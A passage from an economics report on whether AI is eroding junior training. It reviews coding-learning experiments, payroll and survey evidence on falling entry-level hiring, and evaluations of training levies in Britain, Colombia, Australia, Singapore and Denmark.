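| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began by asking questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had AI find faults or confirm that the code worked | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, much the same as the group without AI. Those in the bottom three averaged about 33 per cent. The groups are tiny, and people chose how they worked. Curious or capable programmers may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes, so a firm that required everyone to ask questions might see a smaller benefit.

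Effort helped only when it went into understanding the code. Some participants typed out AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer but didn't improve their scores. The highest average score came from two people who let AI write the code first. This partly supports Garicano's suggestion that juniors could learn by reviewing AI output, as long as they work out for themselves why it is right or wrong. Participants who asked AI to do the reviewing learned the least.

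The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence for the same conclusion because the researchers randomly assigned people to get hints or answers. Hints preserved learning, but answers on demand reduced it. Neither study found that people who used AI reliably learned more than those who worked without it. The best evidence of such a gain is the customer-support study, in which people saw good examples when they needed them and quickly learned how each one turned out. Ide's recommendation that AI assistants explain their reasoning fits these results, although explanations help only people who read them.

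None of these studies follows anyone from beginner to overseer. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools earlier experiments with students, found no reliable difference in results between shorter and longer experiments. But even a long student experiment lasts a small fraction of the time it takes to become a senior lawyer or surgeon. Small losses could add up over a career, or juniors could make up for them once they were responsible for their own work. A firm could find out sooner by regularly testing its trainees without AI and including some work with known errors.

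Using AI in ways that preserve learning also takes more time. The programmers who had AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes. Those who had AI write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes, slightly longer than the 23 minutes for people without AI. A firm that wants its juniors to learn must give up most of the speed that AI offers on their work, at least for a while, and this is a training cost like any other. If the skill is general and the junior may leave, the firm has the same reasons to avoid paying this cost as it does with other training.

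Juniors told to work without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI. After an explicit warning, about 25 per cent still did.

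## Payroll records and employer surveys on junior hiring

Juniors can learn on the job only if a firm hires them. Most of the evidence on AI and careers so far is about hiring, because researchers can track it almost month by month, while a shortage of experts would take years to appear.

### The ADP payroll records

The most detailed records come from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ over 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It followed the same firms throughout, so that clients joining or leaving ADP would not look like changes in employment.

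They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which they measured mainly with ratings of how well a large language model could do each of an occupation's tasks. Software developers are in the most exposed group, and manual labourers and cleaners are in the least exposed.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a gap of 19 per cent, because 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

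By contrast, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. The difference between the age groups comes from hiring, not dismissals. After 2022, firms hired fewer young workers into these occupations, but those already employed became less likely to leave.

Employment growth also varied with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude hand over a task or work through it with the model. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and little different for older workers. Working through tasks with AI had no clear link with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers in their forties.

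Base pay has hardly reacted to AI, and young people's starting pay, after inflation, shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, where the loss of junior work is efficient, junior pay falls and young people choose other careers. Steady pay and lower hiring fit better with firms offering fewer jobs at a wage that cannot easily fall. This is weak evidence about why fewer young people have these jobs, because wages often adjust slowly and the records leave out bonuses and shares.

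In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues by contrast that a first-year associate's documents were worth little because a partner had to check and often redo them. He says firms hired associates to turn them into partners, and the documents helped offset the cost. But if the work was worth as little as he suggests, losing it to AI should not have changed firms' hiring much. The German accounts suggest that apprentices' work, at least, was worth more, since it covered more than two-thirds of what their firms spent on them.

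### Interest rates, the pandemic and other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not estimate how much of it AI caused. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and several other things happened around the time of ChatGPT's release.

The paper tests some of these explanations by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed groups of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed group fell behind growth in the least exposed group, before and after adjusting for other differences between occupations. The margins of error are approximate.

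| Adjustment | Gap at ages 22 to 25 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | ±10 |
| All three | 8 points | ±11 |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that this tightening, the sharpest in four decades, is the most plausible cause of the decline. As Harker reports, they analysed 238 million job advertisements, and those for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in the month that rates began to rise. The decline therefore began eight months before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot explain it.

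Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for what happened later. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, and adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to rates leaves the estimate unchanged. But that adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software or consulting firms.

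**Pandemic over-hiring.** Firms may have cut back because they hired too many people during the pandemic. In the payroll records, hiring fell sharply during the pandemic, but it fell less in exposed occupations, and departures from them fell more. Relative to the least exposed group, young people's employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. That fall had erased the gain by November 2022. It has since continued to about 17 points below the 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal would not explain.

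**Tax changes.** From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research and software development in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. If this were the main cause, leaving out technology firms or computer occupations should shrink the gap. Leaving out the firms shrinks it only slightly, and leaving out the occupations hardly shrinks it at all.

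**Remote work.** Juniors may learn less when their colleagues work from home, which would make them less attractive to hire. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the payroll records and still found a link. They suspect the results differ because the data differ.

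**Education.** Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap and leaves it hard to distinguish from zero. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed group.

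This weakness matters particularly for overseers, because law, consulting and finance employ mostly graduates. In occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell by similar amounts in those more and less exposed to AI. Young people in the professions are having a harder time finding work, but the records are much weaker evidence on whether AI is the reason.

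### Evidence from other records

Government records also show that young people's employment fell in fields exposed to AI. In the US Census Bureau paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used records that link employers to their employees, grouped by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

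Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately. This is surprising if AI was the cause, since few firms could have reorganised their work around the first version of ChatGPT within months. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. By then AI was much better and more firms used it. AI is therefore a more convincing explanation for the recent part of the decline than for its beginning.

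The size of the decline is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true gap in the survey could be zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and some of the jobs missing from its records may have moved to smaller firms. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two estimates are close, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration.

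*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) measures exposure to AI by what people actually do with it as well as what it could do. According to *The Entry Point Is Closing*, a newsletter commentary on the report, AI could in theory handle 94 per cent of software and technical workers' tasks, but people used Claude for only 33 per cent. The commentary also reports that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed occupations had fallen by 14 per cent since 2022, though the result was only just statistically significant. There was no similar fall for older workers, and unemployment had not risen systematically among people in exposed occupations.

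Other researchers compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger made this comparison using American CVs and job advertisements and found that fewer people were entering junior jobs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on workers' use of AI to data on their employers. According to SIEPR's review, they found that AI had changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. Another study in the review found that employment at American firms that bought AI for their staff grew by 10 per cent in the following two years.

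These results can all be true. A firm can grow while hiring fewer juniors, and it may stop recruiting while its existing employees keep their jobs and hours. But firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in ways that are hard to measure. A firm may buy AI because it is growing, and its growth is then weak evidence of what AI did.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) lists several results from outside the United States, which are also mixed. In Sweden, employment fell among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. In Germany, the link was not statistically significant after accounting for remote work and the recession. Across 110 economies, job advertisements for exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

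### What managers say they will do

Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. They asked each manager to imagine needing extra capacity, for years to come, to do work typically done by entry-level employees. For a randomly chosen half, this was standard work, such as maintaining data and simple research. For the rest, it was work requiring professional judgement, such as interpreting information or preparing recommendations for a particular client.

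Managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.2 for standard work and about half a point lower for complex work. Firms would apparently still hire juniors who could do complex work. However, the scenario assumed that beginners already had this ability, which in many professions they develop by doing standard work first.

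Managers also rated how important it was for a person to review the AI's results critically. The average was 4.3 out of 5 for standard work and 0.15 points higher for complex work. Managers could give a high rating without committing any money to review, and the survey did not measure how much their firms would pay for it.

Before the experiment, the managers said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

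| Type of employee | Less hiring | No effect | More hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Experienced | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people, partly to check AI's work. But although the managers put a high value on human review, those who expected to hire fewer experienced people outnumbered those who expected to hire more by over two to one. They may think their existing staff can do the reviewing, at least for two years.

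American surveys find smaller effects so far. According to SIEPR, only 5 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many of those reported gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 per cent of executives said their investments in AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. Surveys like these can easily miss a decline in junior hiring, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample and a firm may not count a job it never advertised as an effect of AI.

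Some employers plan to hire more graduates. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites a spring 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, in which the median employer planned 5.6 per cent more hires from that year's graduating class. The previous autumn's survey had pointed to a 2.4 per cent cut. The survey covers graduate hiring for all kinds of work, so it doesn't rule out cuts in the jobs most exposed to AI. The paper also cites figures from the job site Indeed, where advertisements for entry-level jobs were 7.5 per cent lower in May 2026 than a year earlier and those for senior jobs were 14.7 per cent higher.

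### Hiring at Anthropic and its customers

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), published by the company, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report that juniors make up a shrinking share of its technical hires. Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff, according to figures from the full report quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

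These figures are shares, and the company has tripled in size. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, a department of 100 with 21 juniors, for example, would now have 300 people and 42 juniors. If technical hiring also tripled, a fall from 27 to 9 per cent would leave the number of juniors hired each year unchanged. Anthropic may therefore be training more people than before while relying much more on people whom other firms trained.

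In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of the managers of machine-learning staff and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Wilmers and colleagues also report that by August, Anthropic employees' AI agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents instead. Managers now look more for judgement and independence in applicants, and less for technical knowledge. Anthropic finds people with judgement mostly by recruiting them, which is easier for a fast-growing AI company that can attract experienced people from across its industry than for most firms.

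In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring. These companies are not a representative sample, since they chose to buy an AI product and talk to its maker, but their accounts match the pattern in the payroll records.

### How a fall in hiring affects the number of experts

Even a large fall in hiring takes a long time to affect the number of experts. Suppose 1,000 people enter a profession every year, become experts after 8 years and retire after 40. Each spends 32 years as an expert, so the profession has 32,000 experts.

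If the intake falls by 19 per cent for five years and then recovers, the profession loses 950 people (190 a year), or about 3 per cent of its experts. If the intake never recovers, the number of experts eventually falls by 19 per cent.

| Years since the cut began | Experts lost after a five-year cut | Experts lost after a permanent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 3% | 7% |
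| 30 | 3% | 13% |
| 40 | 3% | 19% |

Nothing changes for the first eight years, and the two cases look the same until the thirteenth year. If junior hiring began to fall in late 2022, the drop would start to reduce the number of experts around the end of 2030. Today's pay for experienced staff therefore cannot show whether firms are training too few successors, unless employers are already competing for experienced people in anticipation of a shortage.

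The outcome depends mostly on how long the cut in junior hiring lasts. A freeze followed by a rebound, which Friebel and colleagues predict, would do little damage to a profession with long careers. In Catrinescu's model, junior jobs reach their low point in 2027. Even a temporary cut would do more damage if careers were shorter. If people left the profession after 24 years instead of 40, each would spend 16 years as an expert, and the five-year cut would remove 6 per cent of experts.

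The 19 per cent is also only a rough stand-in for the fall in intake. It measures a shortfall relative to less exposed occupations. With the actual fall of 11 per cent, the five-year cut would remove less than 2 per cent of experts. But the payroll figure counts everyone aged 22 to 25, including people hired several years ago, so the latest intake may have fallen by more. Some people may also enter the profession at 27 instead of 23.

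### What hiring counts leave out

The calculation assumes that every junior still becomes an expert. If only half of juniors used to become experts, firms could hire 19 per cent fewer and still produce as many experts by training them well enough for 62 per cent to succeed. A firm could also hire as many juniors as before but teach them little, as the hospitals in Beane's study did with many of their surgical trainees. None of the payroll studies measures how much time seniors spend teaching, what juniors work on or what they can do without AI.

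These studies also cannot show that firms underinvest in training, because payroll records include a trainee's wage but not the cost of supervision, the value of the trainee's work, or what a later employer gains from the training.

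## Evaluations of training levies

Several governments have assumed that firms underinvest in training and have charged employers a **training levy** to correct this. The levy either pays for training or is waived for firms that train. The usual justification is that firms that poach trained workers should share the cost of training them.

### Three designs

In the earlier poaching example, the firm does not provide training that costs $50,000 and is worth $60,000, because $16,000 of that value goes to a rival.

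Under a levy-grant scheme, the firm and its rival might each pay $5,000 into a fund, which pays $10,000 to a firm that trains someone. With the grant, the training costs the firm and the worker $40,000, so it goes ahead. The rival has paid $5,000 towards the training and gains $16,000 from it.

A government can instead charge each firm $10,000 and waive the charge for any firm that trains. The first trainee saves the firm as much as the grant would have paid. But once a firm has trained enough people to avoid the charge, it gets nothing for training another, whereas a grant scheme can keep paying.

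A government can also spend the levy on public training, as Brazil has done since the 1940s with a payroll charge that funds industrial training centres. Firms that poach trained workers therefore help pay for the centres. This helps with skills that people can learn in a classroom or workshop, but it gives firms no new reason to let juniors practise on real work.

These charges usually depend on payroll, so a firm that never poaches pays as much as a firm with the same payroll that often does. They can also be expensive because of deadweight, which is spending on training that firms would have provided anyway. If a fund pays $10,000 for each of 100 trainees, and firms would have trained 80 of them without the money, each of the 20 additional trainees costs $50,000.

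### Britain's industrial training boards

Britain tried the levy-grant design on a large scale under the Industrial Training Act of 1964. Ministers set up boards for individual industries, each with members from employers, unions and education. A board charged the firms in its industry a levy and paid grants to those whose training it approved. The engineering board's levy was 2.5 per cent of payroll, five times the rate of today's Apprenticeship Levy.

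Small firms complained about paperwork and about paying for training that mainly benefited large ones. In 1973 Parliament capped most levies at 1 per cent of payroll and told boards to exempt firms that trained well enough for their own needs. This weakened the original purpose, because a levy meant to correct poaching has to reward firms for training people who will later work elsewhere. The government abolished most of the boards in the early 1980s, preferring to leave training to voluntary bodies run by employers.

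Construction kept its training board, and engineering construction also has one. Building workers often move between sites and employers, and large contractors pass much of the work to small subcontractors, so few firms can expect to keep the people they train. Employers in the industry have also continued to support the levy, and the board has to demonstrate that support when it renews its levy proposals.

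The boards' effect on training is hard to measure. Each board covered a whole industry, so there were no similar firms outside the scheme to compare with its members. Apprenticeships in manufacturing declined during the 1970s, but so did manufacturing employment. Without a comparison group, nobody can say with confidence how much of the grant money paid for training that firms would have provided anyway.

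### How the Apprenticeship Levy works

The current British levy dates from April 2017 and applies to large employers in every industry. According to HMRC's *Introduction to the Apprenticeship Levy*, the yearly charge is

levy = 0.5% × pay bill − £15,000

A firm with a pay bill of £10 million owes £35,000, which is a charge of £50,000 minus the £15,000 allowance. A firm with a pay bill of £3 million owes nothing, because the allowance cancels the charge.

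A firm owes the levy whether or not it trains anyone. In England, its payments become credit in an online account that it can spend on approved apprenticeships, so it pays no extra fees for them until the credit runs out. The levy therefore works much like a charge that the government waives for firms that train. Smaller firms that don't owe the levy can also get most of their training costs from the government.

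The balances in firms' levy accounts are notional. In UK Parliament's *Apprenticeship Levy* (2026), a written answer from October, the minister Lilian Greenwood explained that levy revenue goes into general government funds and that ministers set the training budget for England separately. That budget is £3.3 billion for 2026–27, while the balances total £6.7 billion. If large firms spent everything in their accounts, too little would be left for smaller firms, which receive about 30 per cent of apprenticeship spending.

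### What happened to apprenticeships after 2017

The main evaluation, *The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes* (Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues, 2021), linked training records in England to a register of businesses. It found that new apprenticeships fell from about 500,000 a year before the levy to about 390,000 in 2018/19, but that the levy itself probably kept the number higher than it would otherwise have been. The share at the lowest level, roughly equivalent to school exams at 16, fell from as much as 60 per cent to 37 per cent. The share at the higher levels, above school-leaving exams, rose from 4 to 19 per cent.

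Patrignani and colleagues then compared firms that paid the levy with firms of similar size and in similar industries that did not. Their closest comparison included only levy payers with pay bills of up to £8 million. Relative to the other firms, levy payers increased their yearly apprenticeship starts by one to five per 1,000 employees, depending on the level of apprenticeship and how much the firm had trained before.

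This comparison has two weaknesses. A firm just above the £3 million threshold pays almost nothing, so the levy treats it much like an otherwise identical firm just below. The levy may also have affected the comparison group, because there is evidence that firms that did not pay it struggled to get funding for the apprentices they wanted. If so, part of the gap comes from these firms training less, and the levy's effect on the total was smaller than the comparison suggests. Other reforms in the same years, which made apprenticeships longer and required more time away from the job, probably explain some of the overall fall.

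The results allow a rough guess at deadweight, the share of apprentices whom employers would have taken on without the levy. At the two lower levels, these levy payers initially took on about one new apprentice per 100 employees. If they would have continued at that rate without the levy, an increase of 0.3 per 100 would put deadweight at about three in four. Starts were falling elsewhere and might have fallen at these employers too, so the true share may be lower.

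Apprentices have also become older. *Staying the course* (Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite, 2026), written for the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, reports that starts among people aged 16 to 24 have fallen by 35 per cent since the levy began. People aged 25 or over took 51 per cent of new places in 2024/25. Full Fact's *Apprenticeship starts have risen—not fallen—under this government* (2026) points out that total starts have recently recovered somewhat. The Gatsby Foundation's *The impact of policy changes on apprenticeship starts* (2026) found that the official datasets changed their names for courses and levels over the years, so long-term comparisons are only approximate.

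Training an older apprentice can be worth the money. A 30-year-old programmer who learns to find security flaws in AI-written code adds as much to the supply of overseers as a 20-year-old who does the same, though perhaps for fewer years. The more serious concern is that some firms used the levy to pay for training they already provided.

### Relabelling

A firm with £35,000 in its account might already spend £35,000 a year on courses for its managers. If a training provider can redesign those courses to qualify as apprenticeships, the firm can pay for them from the account. The firm then saves £35,000 and the official number of apprenticeships rises, without anyone learning more than before.

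The Learning and Work Institute's *Flex and match* (2025) concludes that large employers too often choose apprenticeships to use up their levy, funding higher-level training for older existing staff. FE Week's *Labour think tank's radical plan to tackle apprenticeship levy's 'abject failure'* reports that the Fabian Society, a think tank linked to the Labour Party, similarly argues that businesses "rebadged" existing training. Neither criticism includes an estimate of how much of the training was new.

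Patrignani and colleagues found no sign that levy payers had cut back on other training. This seems to be only limited evidence against relabelling, because their records cover only publicly funded training. If a firm used to pay privately for a management course and now calls it an apprenticeship, the new apprenticeship appears in the records but the loss of the private course does not.

The UK government's funding decisions suggest that relabelling, or something close to it, was common. According to the factsheet in its *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), some apprenticeships mainly served as professional development for established employees aged 25 and over. In September 2026 the government stopped funding new starters on 16 of these apprenticeships, including those for team leaders, operations managers, coaches and chartered managers.

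### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Ministers had already restricted funding for the most advanced courses. Under the Department for Education's *Changes to funding for level 7 apprenticeships*, public money has paid for new master's-level apprenticeships since January 2026 only if the apprentice is aged 16 to 21, or under 25 in a few cases, such as people who have left care. The department wanted the money to go to people starting their working lives instead of well-qualified people who already have jobs.

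Employers rushed to enrol staff before the deadline. The Department for Education's statistical release *Apprenticeships* reports that master's-level starts were up by 51.9 per cent between August 2025 and January 2026. Chowen's *Apprenticeships for under-19s still sinking* reports that the share of new places going to people under 19 fell to 23.8 per cent over the same months, from about 28 per cent in recent years. The rush shows that firms respond quickly to what the levy will pay for, but it doesn't show how much of this training they would have paid for themselves. The number of master's-level starts in the next few years, when most firms will have to pay, should be much better evidence of deadweight.

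Other changes in August 2026 made levy funds less generous. The government stopped adding 10 per cent to firms' accounts, and new funds now expire after 12 months instead of 24. A levy payer that has used up its account must now pay 25 per cent of the training costs of a new apprentice aged 25 or over, up from 5 per cent. Camden (2026), in *Employers face paying more for training older apprentices*, reports that ministers plan, from September 2027, to let account funds cover only 75 per cent of these costs.

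Alan Milburn, a former cabinet minister, also recommended higher employer contributions for older apprentices in his November 2026 review of youth unemployment. *Milburn sets out apprenticeship shake-up to favour young people* (Camden, 2026) reports that he wants the Treasury to stop withholding hundreds of millions of pounds of levy revenue from training. The higher contributions may reduce deadweight, since a firm is less likely to relabel a course if it has to pay a quarter of the price. They are less certain to make firms hire more young people, because firms mostly recruit according to the work they need done.

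Crawford-Lee and Bourne (2026), in *Government's unpicking apprenticeship deal with employers*, object that employers accepted the levy on the understanding that they would decide what training to buy. Both run organisations that represent or provide apprenticeship training, so they have an interest in the outcome, but employers know more than officials about the skills they lack. *Training reform back to square one*, a critique of Australian policy, argues instead that employers' separate choices are unlikely to add up to a sensible result for the whole country. If poaching causes underinvestment, a levy has to change employers' preferences, but one that lets each firm buy what it wants will mostly pay for skills useful to that firm.

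### Colombia's quota and fee

Colombia's scheme provides much stronger evidence about how firms respond. *Unwilling to Train?* (Caicedo, Espinosa and Seibold, 2022) studied a 2003 reform that required firms to take on apprentices. The minimum was one apprentice for firms with 15 to 29 full-time workers and two for firms with 30 to 49, rising by one for every 20 additional workers. Each firm could take up to twice its minimum.

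A firm could pay a fee equal to the minimum wage instead of taking an apprentice, and a firm that did neither owed a fine of twice that amount. The reform also let firms pay apprentices half the minimum wage during their classroom phase and three-quarters while they worked at the firm.

In a 2020 working paper, Caicedo and colleagues report results for 14,586 manufacturing firms between 1995 and 2009. The number of apprentices rose from under 1,000 just before the reform to over 15,000 just after it. Since hardly any firms had trained apprentices before, very little of this increase can be training that firms would have done anyway.

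The economists also used the quota's thresholds to see which firms wanted apprentices. A firm with 29 workers must have one apprentice and may have up to two, while a firm with 30 must have two and may have up to four. Before the reform, firm sizes showed no unusual pattern around these thresholds. Afterwards, many firms in industries with more highly educated staff, such as chemicals and machinery, stayed just below a threshold, while many in industries with fewer such staff, such as textiles and food, grew just enough to reach one.

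| Response after the reform | Higher-skill industries | Lower-skill industries |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with no apprentices | 63% | 0.3% |
| Firms paying the fee to avoid training | 58% | Almost none |
| Share of all apprentices | 23% | 77% |
| Estimated cost of an apprentice, in workers' time | 1.05 workers | 0.75 of a worker |

The figures in the last row explain those in the other rows. In the lower-skill industries, an average apprentice's training and lower productivity used up three-quarters of a worker's time, so the firm still gained a quarter of a worker. In the higher-skill industries, they used up slightly more than one worker's time, and the firm had to pay the apprentice as well. Many of these firms preferred to pay the fee, even though it was higher than an apprentice's wage.

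The reform had other drawbacks. Firms that took on more apprentices laid off some of their regular workers. In the economists' model, apprentices would have displaced about 1.2 per cent of these workers if wages had stayed fixed. Some firms also changed size only because of the quota.

The long-run gains look larger, with output rising by 3.6 per cent in the model once the apprentices join the skilled workforce. This estimate isn't based on a comparison of firms, and it depends on how much the apprentices learned. Existing skilled workers are worse off in the model because they face more competition.

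Caicedo and colleagues also simulated alternatives. A single subsidy rate for all industries, funded by payroll taxes, would have trained about as many people but concentrated them even more in the lower-skill industries. The best policy they considered was a lower minimum wage for apprentices in the higher-skill industries, where training cost firms most. This would help firms there afford trainees, but the trainees would earn less.

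### Australia's Training Guarantee

From 1990, Australia required all but the smallest employers to spend a minimum share of payroll on training, at first 1 per cent and later 1.5 per cent. Under the Australian Government's *Training Guarantee (Administration) Act 1990* (1990), a firm owed a charge only if it spent less than the minimum. The government suspended the scheme in mid-1994 and abolished it in July 1996.

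Surveys by the Australian Bureau of Statistics show that training then declined:

| July to September | 1993 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Training spending as a share of wages | 2.86% | 2.54% |
| Hours of training per employee | 5.55 | 4.91 |
| Employers providing structured training | 22.6% | 17.8% |

The fall suggests that the guarantee had some effect, perhaps mostly on firms that otherwise trained very little. However, the rule covered every sizeable employer, so the only comparison is between years, and the economy also changed between 1993 and 1996. Firms may also have recorded more of their activities as training while they needed to reach the minimum. If they continued some of these activities after 1994 but stopped recording them as training, the figures exaggerate the decline.

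Much of the spending that the scheme rewarded was probably deadweight, meaning that it would have happened anyway. Average spending in 1993 was almost twice the required 1.5 per cent, so many firms could avoid the charge without changing anything except keeping records to prove they had spent enough. Firms already above the minimum also gained nothing under the scheme by training more people. Baker (1994), in *Training down under*, judged that the uniform levy had not been very successful.

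The guarantee measured what firms spent, so an expensive conference could count for as much as months of supervision. Such a rule can make a firm buy more training, but it gives the firm little reason to care what its workers learn.

### Singapore and Denmark

Singapore's levy is among those most often called successful. Since 1979, employers have paid into a fund that gives grants for approved courses. The levy was originally charged on the wages of low-paid workers, to encourage firms to move into more skilled work. It now applies to all employees, at 0.25 per cent of monthly pay, up to S$11.25 each.

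People who call Singapore's levy a success point mainly to the large number of people who take the courses and to how smoothly the scheme runs. But every employer pays the levy, so there are no similar firms without it to serve as a comparison, and counting course places does not show how many would have been filled without the levy. Singapore's government also spends heavily on training from general taxation, which makes the levy's own effect harder to isolate. The levy is also small. An employer of 100 lawyers would pay at most S$13,500 a year, which would buy some short courses but hardly any of a senior colleague's time.

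Denmark's scheme is closer to what overseers would need, because it helps pay trainees' wages. Since the late 1970s, all employers have paid a yearly contribution for each full-time employee, and a common fund reimburses employers for part of apprentices' pay during the weeks they spend at vocational school. A firm that trains no one therefore helps pay for apprentices who may later work for it. Since 2018, firms that train fewer apprentices than a target based on their workforce have paid an extra charge.

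Employers' organisations and unions have supported the Danish fund for decades, whereas Britain's boards did not achieve such lasting support outside construction. But the fund has not given Denmark enough training places, and for much of that time some students who could not find an employer had to do their practical training at a college. As in Singapore, there is no untreated group to use in estimating the fund's effect. Much of the reimbursement must also go to firms that would have taken apprentices anyway.

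### Whether a levy could reach overseers

England's levy has paid for some of the training that produces overseers. The solicitor apprenticeship is a master's-level course that takes five or six years, which apprentices complete while working at a law firm. Under the 2026 rules, an 18-year-old can still start one with public funding, but a 23-year-old graduate usually cannot. Ministers wanted to stop firms from using the levy for staff who were already well qualified, but they also withdrew it from many people at the start of a legal career.

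The levy also covers only a small part of the cost of such training, because it pays for courses and assessment but not for the apprentice's wages or senior colleagues' time. Those two items made up 85 per cent of German firms' spending on apprentices in the surveys described earlier. *Let levy funds pay foundation apprentice wages and create VCSEs* (Camden, 2026) reports that the Fabian Society has proposed using levy funds to pay half the wages of people on foundation apprenticeships, a new entry-level programme that only 160 people joined in its first nine months. If firms hesitate to take on beginners even when the courses are free, course fees are probably not the main obstacle.

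A levy that covered the full cost would have to be much higher. Suppose a law firm with a pay bill of £10 million loses £50,000 a year on each trainee after AI has taken over the simple work. Its present levy of £35,000 would not cover the loss on one trainee. Covering five would take £250,000, or 2.5 per cent of the pay bill, the same rate that the engineering board once charged. If the rate were much lower and firms could pay it instead of training, the Colombian results suggest that many law and consulting firms would do so. The fund could still use their money for grants to firms willing to train.

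Officials would then have to distinguish training for overseers from ordinary courses. English levy funds can now pay for short courses in "AI leadership", which last 30 to 140 hours and cover strategy, procurement and governance. These may be useful, but a manager could complete one without learning to find a mistake in a contract. Officials can easily check titles, hours and spending, but firms can easily meet requirements based on them by relabelling ordinary courses.

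A fund could instead test what trainees can do. An examiner might give them AI-written contracts with known errors at the start of training and every year after. The fund could then pay part of the grant only if trainees caught more errors than before. Professional bodies that already examine lawyers or accountants could run these tests, but they would have to keep replacing the errors as AI improved, and firms would coach trainees for the test. Like a certificate, a public result would also make good reviewers easier to poach.

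Even a perfect test would not prevent deadweight, because the best trainees might come from firms that would have trained them anyway. The fund could reduce deadweight by paying only for trainees above a firm's past average, but this would penalise firms that had kept training. A firm that still trained ten people a year would get nothing, while one that had cut its intake from ten to two could get grants for returning to five.

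## Evaluations of subsidies and of publicly funded professional training

Instead of charging employers, a government can use general taxation to pay them to train staff. Much of this money may also be deadweight. It passes from taxpayers to firms, so it isn't destroyed, but the taxes that raise it discourage some work and investment, and the government could have spent it on something else.

### Free courses for low-skilled staff in England

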